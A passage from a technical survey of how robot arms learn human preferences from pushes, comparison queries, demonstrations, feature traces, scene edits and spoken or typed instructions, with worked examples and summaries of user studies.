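| What participants rated | Fixed baseline | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
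| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| They could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are large and significant, but the last is not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning arm would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. People could tell that the arm had improved, but were less clear about what it was doing while it learned.

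The fixed baseline was easy to beat, especially because the learning arm had only one weight to correct. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the learning robot with a stronger baseline, a robot that kept the deformed path after each push but learned nothing about the reward. In a task with a laptop, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections. The robot that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person. This suggests that learning the reward does more than stop the robot from returning to its old path.

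### One feature at a time

In the example above, the user wanted more distance from the laptop but accidentally tilted the cup, which lowered the weight on uprightness from 0.5 to 0.4. Side effects like this are hard to avoid when pushing an arm with seven joints. The user then has to make another correction to undo the unintended change.

In 2018, the same group proposed a rule that assumes each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the laptop weight still rises to 0.4, but the uprightness weight stays at 0.5. The user can teach a different feature with the next push.

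Losey and colleagues first compared a robot that updated every weight with a robot that updated only one, using a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the first robot during 5.24 time steps on average, and the second during 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

Results with twelve real participants were mixed. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, the one-feature rule produced significantly more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the rule kept the angle's weight more accurate but made the height's weight significantly less accurate. One possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with the rule, and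 participants reported less need to undo its mistakes. But the rule did not significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed. The experimenters had told participants which rule the robot was using, which a household user might not know.

Both rules treat every push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people doing intricate tasks often make several related corrections. For example, someone might lift the cup to clear a vase and then lower it again. If each push updated the weight on height separately, the two updates would largely cancel out, even though the pushes together show that the person wants the cup low except over the vase.

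### Choosing which motions to compare

To correct an arm by hand, a person has to be within reach of it and move it reasonably well. A preference query asks for less. It shows the person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. A robot that picks pairs at random may therefore need many answers, so the choice of pairs matters.

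Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the system construct pairs that rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out all the weights that favour the rejected option, so the best question would split the set of possible weights in half. Since people do make mistakes, an answer lowers the probability of each candidate without eliminating it. The method, called volume removal, chooses the pair expected to remove the most probability in total. In a simulated driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions this way.

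Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal, which gives two identical motions the highest possible score. People choose each of two identical motions half the time, whatever their weights are, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights. Volume removal counts this as removing half the probability, but the probabilities return to their previous values when the robot rescales them to add up to 1. The method had worked in practice because the search for a good pair usually settled on a different pair before it found an identical one.

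The pairs that volume removal did find could still be very hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain instead. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The information gain from a question Q is

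IG(Q) = H(answer) − E_θ[H(answer | θ)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. This remaining uncertainty comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A good question is therefore one where the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. The formula also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the weights.

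The earlier example had three possible weights on laptop distance, 0, 1 and 2, with equal prior probability and β = 1. Suppose the robot can show pairs of motions that differ only in their distance from the laptop. The next table gives the probability that the person chooses the farther motion under each weight, followed by the two terms of the formula and the scores from both methods.

| Difference in distance | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
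|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The two methods rank the questions in opposite orders. The robot can predict the answer somewhat better with a difference of 3 than with a difference of 1, which makes the question less useful. But the person finds the question much easier to answer, which outweighs this loss. If the person picks the nearer motion when the difference is 3, the probability that they don't care about the laptop rises from 33% to 91%. With a difference of 1, the same choice would raise it only to 56%, because the person could easily have chosen by mistake.

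Even with a huge difference in distance, the answer would give no more than about 0.32 bits, since people with a weight of 1 and people with a weight of 2 would both choose the farther motion. A trade-off can separate them. Suppose the motion that stays 3 farther from the laptop is also longer, which lowers its reward by 4.5. Only someone with a weight of 2 would tend to choose it, and the answer would give about 0.44 bits.

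Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal when the weights are sampled from the posterior. Both methods choose one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments, with 100 randomly chosen rewards in each. Learning was faster with information gain in all four, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, particularly at the start. Fifteen real people then answered questions about simulated driving and a task in which a robot throws an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier in all three settings.

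In the driving and tossing tasks, participants also preferred the final motion based on the reward learned through information gain. The experimenters did not make this comparison for the Fetch arm because finding its best motion took too much computation. The study therefore shows that information gain produces easier questions for an arm, but not whether people prefer the resulting motion.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the information gain of each question, and proved that the robot should stop when even the best question's information gain is less than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should show the pair that differs by 3 but not the pair that differs by 1.

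All of this relies on the Boltzmann-rational model to predict which questions are easy. If β is set too high, the model will predict confident answers to questions that people find difficult. A question can also be informative for the robot without showing the user much about what the robot has learned. Other researchers worked on showing users what was learned.

### Demonstrations before questions

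Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while learning from comparisons alone is very inefficient. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to get a rough posterior over the weights, which then serves as the prior for choosing comparison questions. If the demonstrations already show that the user wants the cup upright, the robot can ask about the laptop instead.

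The same demonstrations and answers lead to the same posterior in any order, but the order affects which questions the robot asks. The robot chooses better questions once it has seen a demonstration, and people can give the same demonstration at any time. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites a proof from an expanded version of the DemPref work that collecting demonstrations first is optimal. Merker and colleagues have since developed a more informed prior that allows for what demonstrations may have failed to convey.

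### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit a single formula. They treated each one as a choice from a set of options C, with a rule ψ that turns every option into a robot motion:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum covers every option c′ in C. If an option corresponds to several possible motions, the formula uses their average reward. To learn from a new kind of feedback, a designer only has to specify the options and the motion each one stands for.

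| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | The motion each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any motion | The motion itself |
| Comparison | Either of the two motions shown | The motion itself |
| Push | Any push | The planned path, deformed by the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | The arm stops where it is, or completes its plan |
| Instruction | Any instruction in the robot's domain | All motions that fit the instruction, equally likely |
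| Hand-written reward | Any reward the engineer could have written | The motion which that reward produces |

The formula also applies to behaviour that doesn't look like teaching, such as pressing the off switch. With the same three possible laptop weights, suppose finishing the delivery is worth 1 in reward but brings the cup 2 units closer to the laptop than stopping now. The advantage of stopping is then 2w − 1. With β = 1, a person presses the switch 27% of the time if w = 0, 73% if w = 1 and 95% if w = 2. If the person presses it, the probability that they don't care about the laptop falls from 33% to 14%.

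By the same logic, doing nothing is also a choice, and here it raises that probability to 70%. This is reasonable if the person was watching and could reach the switch, but if they were looking at their phone, the robot has learned something false.

When a person gives an instruction, the formula lets the robot consider what they could have said instead. An arm that never moves literally complies with "don't go over the laptop", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. This makes it more likely that the person wants the cup delivered by another route.

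Jeon and colleagues warn that when the robot has to guess which options the person chose from, it may guess wrong. In a comparison, the robot knows both options because it has just shown them to the person. In a demonstration, it has to assume which other motions the person considered, which is the weakness the earlier grid experiment exposed.

### What the timing of a correction adds

The methods described so far use the direction of a push but ignore how long the person waited before pushing, which can help identify where they want the arm to go. Suppose the arm is heading for the left side of the desk. If the person wants it to go only slightly beyond its current target, the motion will look fine for most of the way and they will probably wait. An early push makes a place on the far right more likely.

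Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 corrections from 120 people. The participants had supervised a seven-jointed arm as it placed blocks in matching holes, sometimes aiming for the wrong place. Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict when people would step in for each possible goal, and another to relate the goal to where people grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. The combined estimate is roughly

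P(goal | time, push) ∝ P(time | goal) · P(push | goal)

At the start of a correction, this combination of timing and push identified the goal more accurately than either alone, as long as the data excluded corrections made in the last 10% of the motion. When the data included those, the push alone did better. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. It therefore helps only early in a correction, when the robot could use it to start helping sooner. The study inferred a location, not reward weights, so it is unclear whether timing would help a robot learn how much someone cares about the laptop.

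The study also provides evidence about why people intervene. A model that used seven aspects of the arm's motion, including its direction and how consistently it moved, predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency measure from a Boltzmann-rational model. Many participants waited until the motion was nearly over, so a robot that treats every moment without a push as approval would have wrongly concluded that they approved of the earlier motion.

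### Learning without a list of features

Most of these methods require features specified in advance. Mehta and Losey removed that requirement with a neural network that maps the state of the arm and the objects around it directly to a reward. The reward of a trajectory is still the sum of the rewards of its states.

Without features, the network needs many comparisons, and Mehta and Losey generate most of them automatically. They make many slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and train the network to score the original higher. For a correction, they train it to prefer the person's version to both distorted copies and the robot's planned motion. For an answer to a preference query, they use only the two motions shown, because the person may have disliked both and picked the less bad one. In each case, training minimises −log P(preferred motion), using the same formula as for preference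 queries with β = 1.

The method trains three networks on the same data from different random starting points. The robot treats disagreement between the networks about which of two motions is better as uncertainty, and uses the information gain formula to choose a pair to ask about. A trajectory optimiser then finds the motion with the highest average reward across the three networks.

Mehta and Losey first compared mixtures of feedback using simulated people, who taught an existing model of robot arm to carry coffee low over a table or around a laptop. The robot always received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than six pieces of only one or two kinds. The result did not differ significantly from that of a Bayesian baseline that received the same mixture and knew all the relevant features.

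In a study with a physical arm, fifteen participants each taught one of three tasks using this method and three others that also had no preset features. The tasks were to carry a cup low over the table, stay away from the user, and scoop and pour with a cup. The new method had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives in the task of staying away from the user. In the other two tasks, it significantly outperformed two of them but not the third, which copied the participant's actions. Participants also preferred it to the same two methods. Their ratings may have been affected by the time needed to teach and train each method, which was over 15 minutes for those two and about 10 for the new one.

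The network relies on the assumption that people's motions are better than slightly distorted copies of them. This assumption fails if someone makes the same mistake every time. If a person can't reach across the table, their demonstrations will all stop short, and the network will learn that stopping short is good. Mehta and Losey suggest that comparisons could correct this, since the person can still recognise a motion that goes all the way across.

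In the comparison with DemPref, a list of features helped only when it included every relevant feature. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. When DemPref had all three relevant features, it had significantly lower regret than the neural network. When it was missing one, the network did better, and DemPref's regret increased as it received more answers. It had to explain every answer using the other two features. If a person chooses a motion because it keeps the cup low, for example, a robot without a feature for height may conclude that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

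## 2018–2026: teaching the robot which features matter

A missing feature can mislead a robot whether it learns from pushes or comparisons. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it passes too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the height of its hand above the table. It therefore learns to move closer to the table, which she did not intend.

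Keeping a posterior over the weights does not prevent this. Every set of weights leaves out the same feature, so new evidence only moves probability from one wrong set of weights to another. Researchers first looked for ways to detect the problem, then for ways to let people show or tell the robot which feature it was missing.

### Detecting that no reward fits

In most methods, the engineer fixes the rationality parameter β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the weights. If the relevant feature is on the list, some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look fairly consistent, and the estimate of β is high. If the feature is missing, the behaviour looks erratic under every set of weights, and the estimate is low. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing about the weights from the person's feedback.

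Suppose the robot measures clearance from the laptop and closeness to the table. It considers two possible users, one who cares only about the laptop and one who cares only about the table. Motion F scores 0.9 for laptop clearance and 0.2 for closeness to the table, G scores 0.2 and 0.9, and H scores 0.2 and 0.4. H stays farthest from the person's body, a distance the robot doesn't measure. The robot allows β to be 10 (consistent) or 0.1 (almost random), and starts with all four combinations of user and β equally likely.

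| What the user cares about | β | Posterior if the user picks F | Posterior if the user picks H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Laptop | 0.1 | 21% | 49% |
| Table | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Table | 0.1 | 19% | 50% |

If the user picks F, the robot becomes 81% sure that they care about the laptop. If they pick H, it becomes 99% sure that β is low, and its beliefs about the laptop and the table hardly change. With β fixed at 10, the robot would become 88% sure after H that the user wants the cup close to the table.

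When β is low, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the feedback and carry on. Since the weights and β can trade off against each other, Bobu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1.

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations from twelve people, who guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

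The method behaved as it should in two tasks. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

Two further cases were harder. With a different starting position, some of the motions that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The method can therefore fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature varies with it, as in the opening example of this kind of error.

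The other hard case involved a feature the robot did have. It measured closeness to the table by summing the distance at every point along the path, so the best possible demonstration would lower the cup immediately and then slide it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which suggests that the feature didn't measure quite what they meant by closeness. A single demonstration of this kind left the robot unsure, but all twelve together led it to the correct weights.

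### Judging a push while the arm moves

Comparing many combinations of weights and β takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut based on effort. A person who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, they probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the weakest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u_H:

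β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight given to effort. With k = 7, λ = 1 and a push of strength 5, β̂ is about 3.5 if the weakest sufficient push has strength 4.9, but 0.22 if that push has strength 3.

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that the person was correcting a feature it knows about. To do this it uses recordings in which the experimenters had told people what to correct. In simplified form, the new update rule is

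θ_new = θ_old + αp[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)]

With p = 1 this is the usual rule for learning from a push, and with p = 0 the weights stay the same.

Twelve people first made single pushes to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The estimate of β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features substantially, so a robot that learned from every push would learn false preferences.

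Another twelve people then corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they needed to correct. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β in those tasks, and made no significant difference in the others. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning. But they did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding what they wanted or on doing the task their way. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction prevents unintended learning but leaves the original problem unfixed.

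Bobu and colleagues pointed out two further limits. A robot with a very flexible reward can find an explanation for almost any single piece of feedback, so it may need a lot of varied feedback before it notices that something is missing. The robot also cannot tell from a low β whether the feature list is incomplete or the Boltzmann-rational model describes the person poorly.

### Teaching a missing feature with traces

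*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed a type of input that teaches the robot one feature at a time, for use after it detects that a feature is missing. More demonstrations of the whole task would mix the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the laptop no longer matters. The trace shows only what the feature is, and the robot should not copy the motion, since it starts in the worst possible place. The robot can learn how much weight to give the feature afterwards from ordinary feedback, such as the correction that revealed the problem.

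A neural network learns to give each state a feature value φ(s). For two states on the same trace, with s_i before s_j, it uses the formula for preference queries:

P(s_i has the higher value) = exp(φ(s_i)) / (exp(φ(s_i)) + exp(φ(s_j)))

The training loss is −log P, summed over pairs of states. If the network gives the earlier state 0.8 and the later one 0.3, P is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the values are swapped, the loss is 0.97, so training pushes them into the right order. A trace with 20 states contains 190 such pairs, whereas a preference query yields only one comparison. Because the pairs overlap heavily, they provide less information than 190 separate answers would, but still a lot for one short movement.

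A second part of the loss puts different traces on the same scale. It pushes the starting states of all traces towards the same value, and does the same for the final states. With order alone, one trace might run from 1 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0, although both began above the laptop. By default, the method assumes that a trace starts near 1 and ends near 0. If such a trace is difficult to give, the person can supply other values for the two ends.

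*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the whole task so the robot can learn how the features combine. Learning the features separately can reduce the data the robot needs and help the reward generalise to new situations.

Teaching with traces assumes that the person knows which feature they want to teach, which is reasonable just after they have corrected the robot. The person also has to choose informative starting points, although the robot could suggest some.

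Recording traces is still extra work. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, avoided this by using the choices people already make when they browse robot behaviours. They had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot, from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. They then trained a network to give similar features to the behaviours a person tried out and different features to those the person ignored.

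These features then helped predict the rankings of 42 other people. For videos and sounds, the predictions were more accurate than those from features learned without human input, but for head movements they were only as accurate as those from a random network. The study did not involve a robot arm, and the features do not have names that a user could check.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

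Moving an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table's edge, its path length and its posture. A network can therefore fit a feature trace perfectly and still learn the wrong feature. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, proposed that the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path and posture stay the same, only the object that moved can explain the improvement.

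Scene edits can also express preferences that have little to do with the arm. For example, correcting the robot's motion can't directly show that a person wants an open cup on the table to stay away from the laptop. In an extended-reality system, where the person works with a virtual robot and virtual objects, they can also swap a full cup for an empty one.

The method, FERRET, learns from both robot traces and scene edits. Its most reliable version, the relational model, describes each object by its position and distance relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The same small network scores every object, and a formula that approximates the maximum combines the scores into one feature value between 0 and 1, so one object in the wrong place is enough to make the value high.

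With relative positions, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left gives the same input as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. The model can therefore apply what it learns from scene edits to motions of the arm. Two other versions use a graph that links the hand to the objects and the objects to one another, so the network can learn which relationships matter.

Ngui and colleagues compared these models with the original feature-trace method by drawing flat maps of the space the arm can reach. Each map is coloured by the value of the feature at each position, with high values where the robot should not go. A map of the true feature appears beside the map of the learned one, with the outline of the laptop and the traces drawn on top. A viewer can see at once if the high values are over the wrong object or spread too far.

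In the simplest scene, the feature to learn was being over the laptop. All the models learned it from robot traces, although one of the graph models needed more data. Only the relational model learned roughly the same feature from scene edits as from robot traces. With scene edits, the graph models marked too large an area, and the original method found only small patches directly above the laptop because its input described the scene in too little detail.

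A second scene had a cup next to the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, so the robot traces did not show which object mattered. None of the models learned the right one, and all of them gave high values to the area where both objects had originally been. When the laptop moved in the traces and the cup stayed in place, the relational model's map came close to the true one. The graph models again marked too large an area, and the original method still did not connect the feature with the laptop.

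In the third scene, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The training data included closed-cup traces, along which the feature was supposed to stay constant. The graph models did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. The original method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it produced the same map in both cases.

Besides the maps, Ngui and colleagues reported the average squared error and two measures of whether the model ranked positions correctly. A map that marks too wide an area can still rank many positions in the right order, so the ranking measures may overstate its accuracy. The maps show this error more clearly, but only when there is a map of the true feature to compare them with. A real user would have only the learned map and would have to judge whether it looks right.

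The evidence is still preliminary. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether other people would find scene edits natural or make them accurately. They also tested only whether the models learned the feature, not whether they learned how much weight a person puts on it. They suggest that edits that make a motion only just acceptable could reveal that weight.

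### Using language to say what matters

People can also tell the robot what matters. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The demonstration shows how to do the task, and the instruction indicates which parts of the scene are relevant.

The robot in the experiments represents a scene with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. For each demonstration, the language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of these numbers, then marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to produce a relevance mask. For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask has 1s for the positions of the hand and the laptop and 0s for everything else.

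The simplest way to use a mask is to replace every irrelevant number with zero before the reward network sees it. But if the language model makes a mistake, the network then has no access to information it needs. Hwang and colleagues instead keep all the numbers and add a penalty during training. They add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measure how much the reward changes:

L_mask = average of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

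Here m_j is the mask for number j, so relevant numbers contribute nothing to the penalty. The full training loss is

L = L_IRL + λL_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, which is low when the demonstrations are likely under the learned reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but the network has learned to add 0.3 times the person's position to the reward because the two happened to be correlated in the demonstrations. Noise of 0.5 in the person's position changes the reward by 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15. Reducing the factor to 0.1 cuts the penalty to 0.05. If the mask is wrong and the person's position does matter, the network can keep using the position as long as this improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty.

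The reward network also receives the instruction, which a pretrained language encoder converts into numbers. These numbers scale and shift the description of the scene before the network calculates the reward. One network can therefore serve many preferences without the robot having to train a new one for each user.

### Working out what a vague instruction means

An instruction such as "Stay away" leaves out what to stay away from. Hwang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A second language model, GPT-5, receives both paths, the instruction and a description of the scene, and suggests a fuller instruction that would explain the difference.

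For example, the shortest path might pass 20 centimetres from the laptop and 50 from the person, while the demonstration passes 50 centimetres from each. The demonstrator went out of their way to avoid the laptop, so "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, the language model returns all of them, and each becomes an extra training example. The clarified instructions then go to the first language model, which produces the masks.

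Hwang and colleagues tested this step on six simple preferences, each about staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The vague instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"). The suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time, with an average of 1.12 suggestions per instruction.

Clarification also made the masks more accurate, mainly by removing irrelevant numbers. With vague instructions, 53% of the numbers the masks marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 71% after clarification and 79% with clear instructions. Clarification slightly reduced the share of relevant numbers the masks included, from 91% to 88%; with clear instructions, they included all of them. A demonstration can therefore supply much, but not all, of what a vague instruction leaves out.

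### What the masks add

These experiments mainly compared the method with a network that received the same demonstrations and instructions but did not use masks. In simulation, this baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar win rate. The penalty worked with both perfect masks and masks from the language model. Replacing irrelevant numbers with zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

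With vague instructions, using both clarification and the penalty gave a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the baseline trained on the original wording. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate set of instructions, and choosing that set requires knowing the right answers.

They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, covering 50 preferences. With masks from the language model, regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's. With perfect masks it was 59.4% lower, which suggests that better masks would improve the results. The demonstrations came from two experts who followed assigned preferences, and the robot chose its motions from a set of recorded ones. The experiment shows that the method can handle real demonstrations, but it didn't test whether untrained users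 could teach a robot their own preferences this way.

### Combining speech with a push

People often explain what they want while they are correcting the robot. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a push with whatever the person says at the same time. One language model identifies the features that the person is talking about. Another suggests how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is in the suggestion. The update for each feature i is

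θ_i,new = θ_i,old + (σ_i²Δφ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_iσ_i² + 1)

Here Δφ_i is the change in the feature caused by the push. The variance σ_i² is small when the language model is confident, and the new weight then depends mostly on the model's suggestion. The push has more influence when the person's remark is vague. Λ_i is large when the person did not mention the feature, so the weight on that feature barely changes.

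In an earlier example, a push away from the laptop improved clearance by 0.4 but accidentally tilted the cup, lowering uprightness by 0.1. Suppose the person also says "Keep away from the laptop", and the language model suggests increasing the laptop weight by 0.5. With σ² = 0.25 and Λ = 1, that weight rises by 0.48. The language model suggests no change to the uprightness weight, which falls by only 0.001 with σ² = 10 and Λ = 100, so the person's instruction has almost completely removed the side effect of the push.

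In a simulated arm task, the error in the weights fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 with pushes and speech. Using language only to select the relevant features gave an error of 0.100, so most of the benefit in this task came from the suggested changes to the weights. In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, selecting the relevant features reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and the full method reduced it to 0.08.

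Twelve expert users also taught a Franka arm more accurately with the full method than with pushes alone. In a driving study with 15 non-experts, the full method had significantly lower error than either pushes or language alone. Participants found it easier to understand than pushes alone, though not significantly easier to use. They often gave indirect instructions, such as "move to the right lane", that matched none of the robot's features. This may explain why the push was more useful here than in simulation.

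### Editing the feature list

Both of these methods use language to decide which parts of an existing description matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a method, FLEX, that changes the list of features itself. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

- **Add** a feature for distance from the laptop, including the code that calculates it.
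- **Generalise** this feature to all electronic devices, so that it also covers a phone.
- **Mask** features that no longer matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX achieved a normalised reward of at least 0.91 on each of seven simple navigation tasks. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 on tasks that required nothing else, but as low as 0.59 on the others. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so making separate edits was more reliable.

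Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm over a series of changing scenes. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intentions than both the method that only adds features and one that starts with a long list and removes the irrelevant ones. They were teaching assigned preferences that a language model could easily guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX does less well with unusual personal preferences. It also ignores how strong a preference is, so from "Stay even further away from the laptop" it learns only that the laptop matters.

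A person can inspect a list of named features more easily than a neural network's reward. But even when the list is right, the weights can be wrong if the person's teaching conveyed one of the features poorly. Work from 2026 addresses this problem with robots that ask about such features.

### Learning how behaviour relates to reward

Most of the methods in this section still assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, even if they treat β or the features as uncertain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is already known.

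The network has two parts. The first, f, turns a set of trajectories into a summary of the task. The second, g, uses this summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises

average of [g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s)]²

where R(s) is the known reward. The states with known rewards do not have to come from the trajectories. It is often better to sample them more widely, so that the network also learns the reward in places that the person never visited.

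This approach can learn from behaviour that would mislead a standard method. If someone always points to the mirror image of the place they want, a Boltzmann-rational model would infer that they want the mirror image. A network trained on enough examples with known goals can learn to reverse the error, because each gesture still identifies one goal. If the person pointed at random, no method could recover the goal from the gesture.

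Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predicted reward approaches the mean of the true posterior. Planning with this mean gives the highest expected reward possible given the behaviour, as Ramachandran and Amir had found for Bayesian IRL. The proof assumes that people behave the same way during training and use, but nobody has to describe that behaviour in advance.

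They tested the method on a simulated arm and scored its final position. A score of 0 meant it was no closer to the goal than at the start, and 1 meant it was exactly at the goal. In one task, the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the network saw only gestures in which the robot's hand reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the behaviour or assume it is close to optimal scored 0 or less.

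The main drawback is the amount of training data required. The standard experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. When the simulated hand circled around the wrong position, the scores were 0.93 on a reaching task and 0.78 on picking up and placing an object. With 80 tasks and 100 known rewards per task, they fell to 0.50 and 0.02. Reaching may therefore be possible with data that people collect by hand, but picking up and placing an object needs far more.

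All the behaviour in these experiments was simulated, and the simulator supplied the rewards. People in a home cannot give a robot thousands of numerical rewards, so someone would first have to estimate them from ratings, comparisons or other feedback. When the states with known rewards did not cover everywhere the arm might go, the network sometimes inferred high rewards for the wrong places, and the robot learned to go there instead of to the goal.

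## 2017–2025: showing people what the robot has learned through its motions

A list of weights is hard to interpret, and a neural network's reward is even harder. Watching the robot move is often an easier way to check a reward, as with Abbeel and Ng's simulated car. But the viewer then has the same problem the robot had during teaching, because they must infer the reward from a few motions and many rewards may fit. From 2017, researchers studied how to choose motions that make this inference easier, and how to turn watching into a test that a robot with the wrong reward would fail.

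### Choosing motions that teach the viewer

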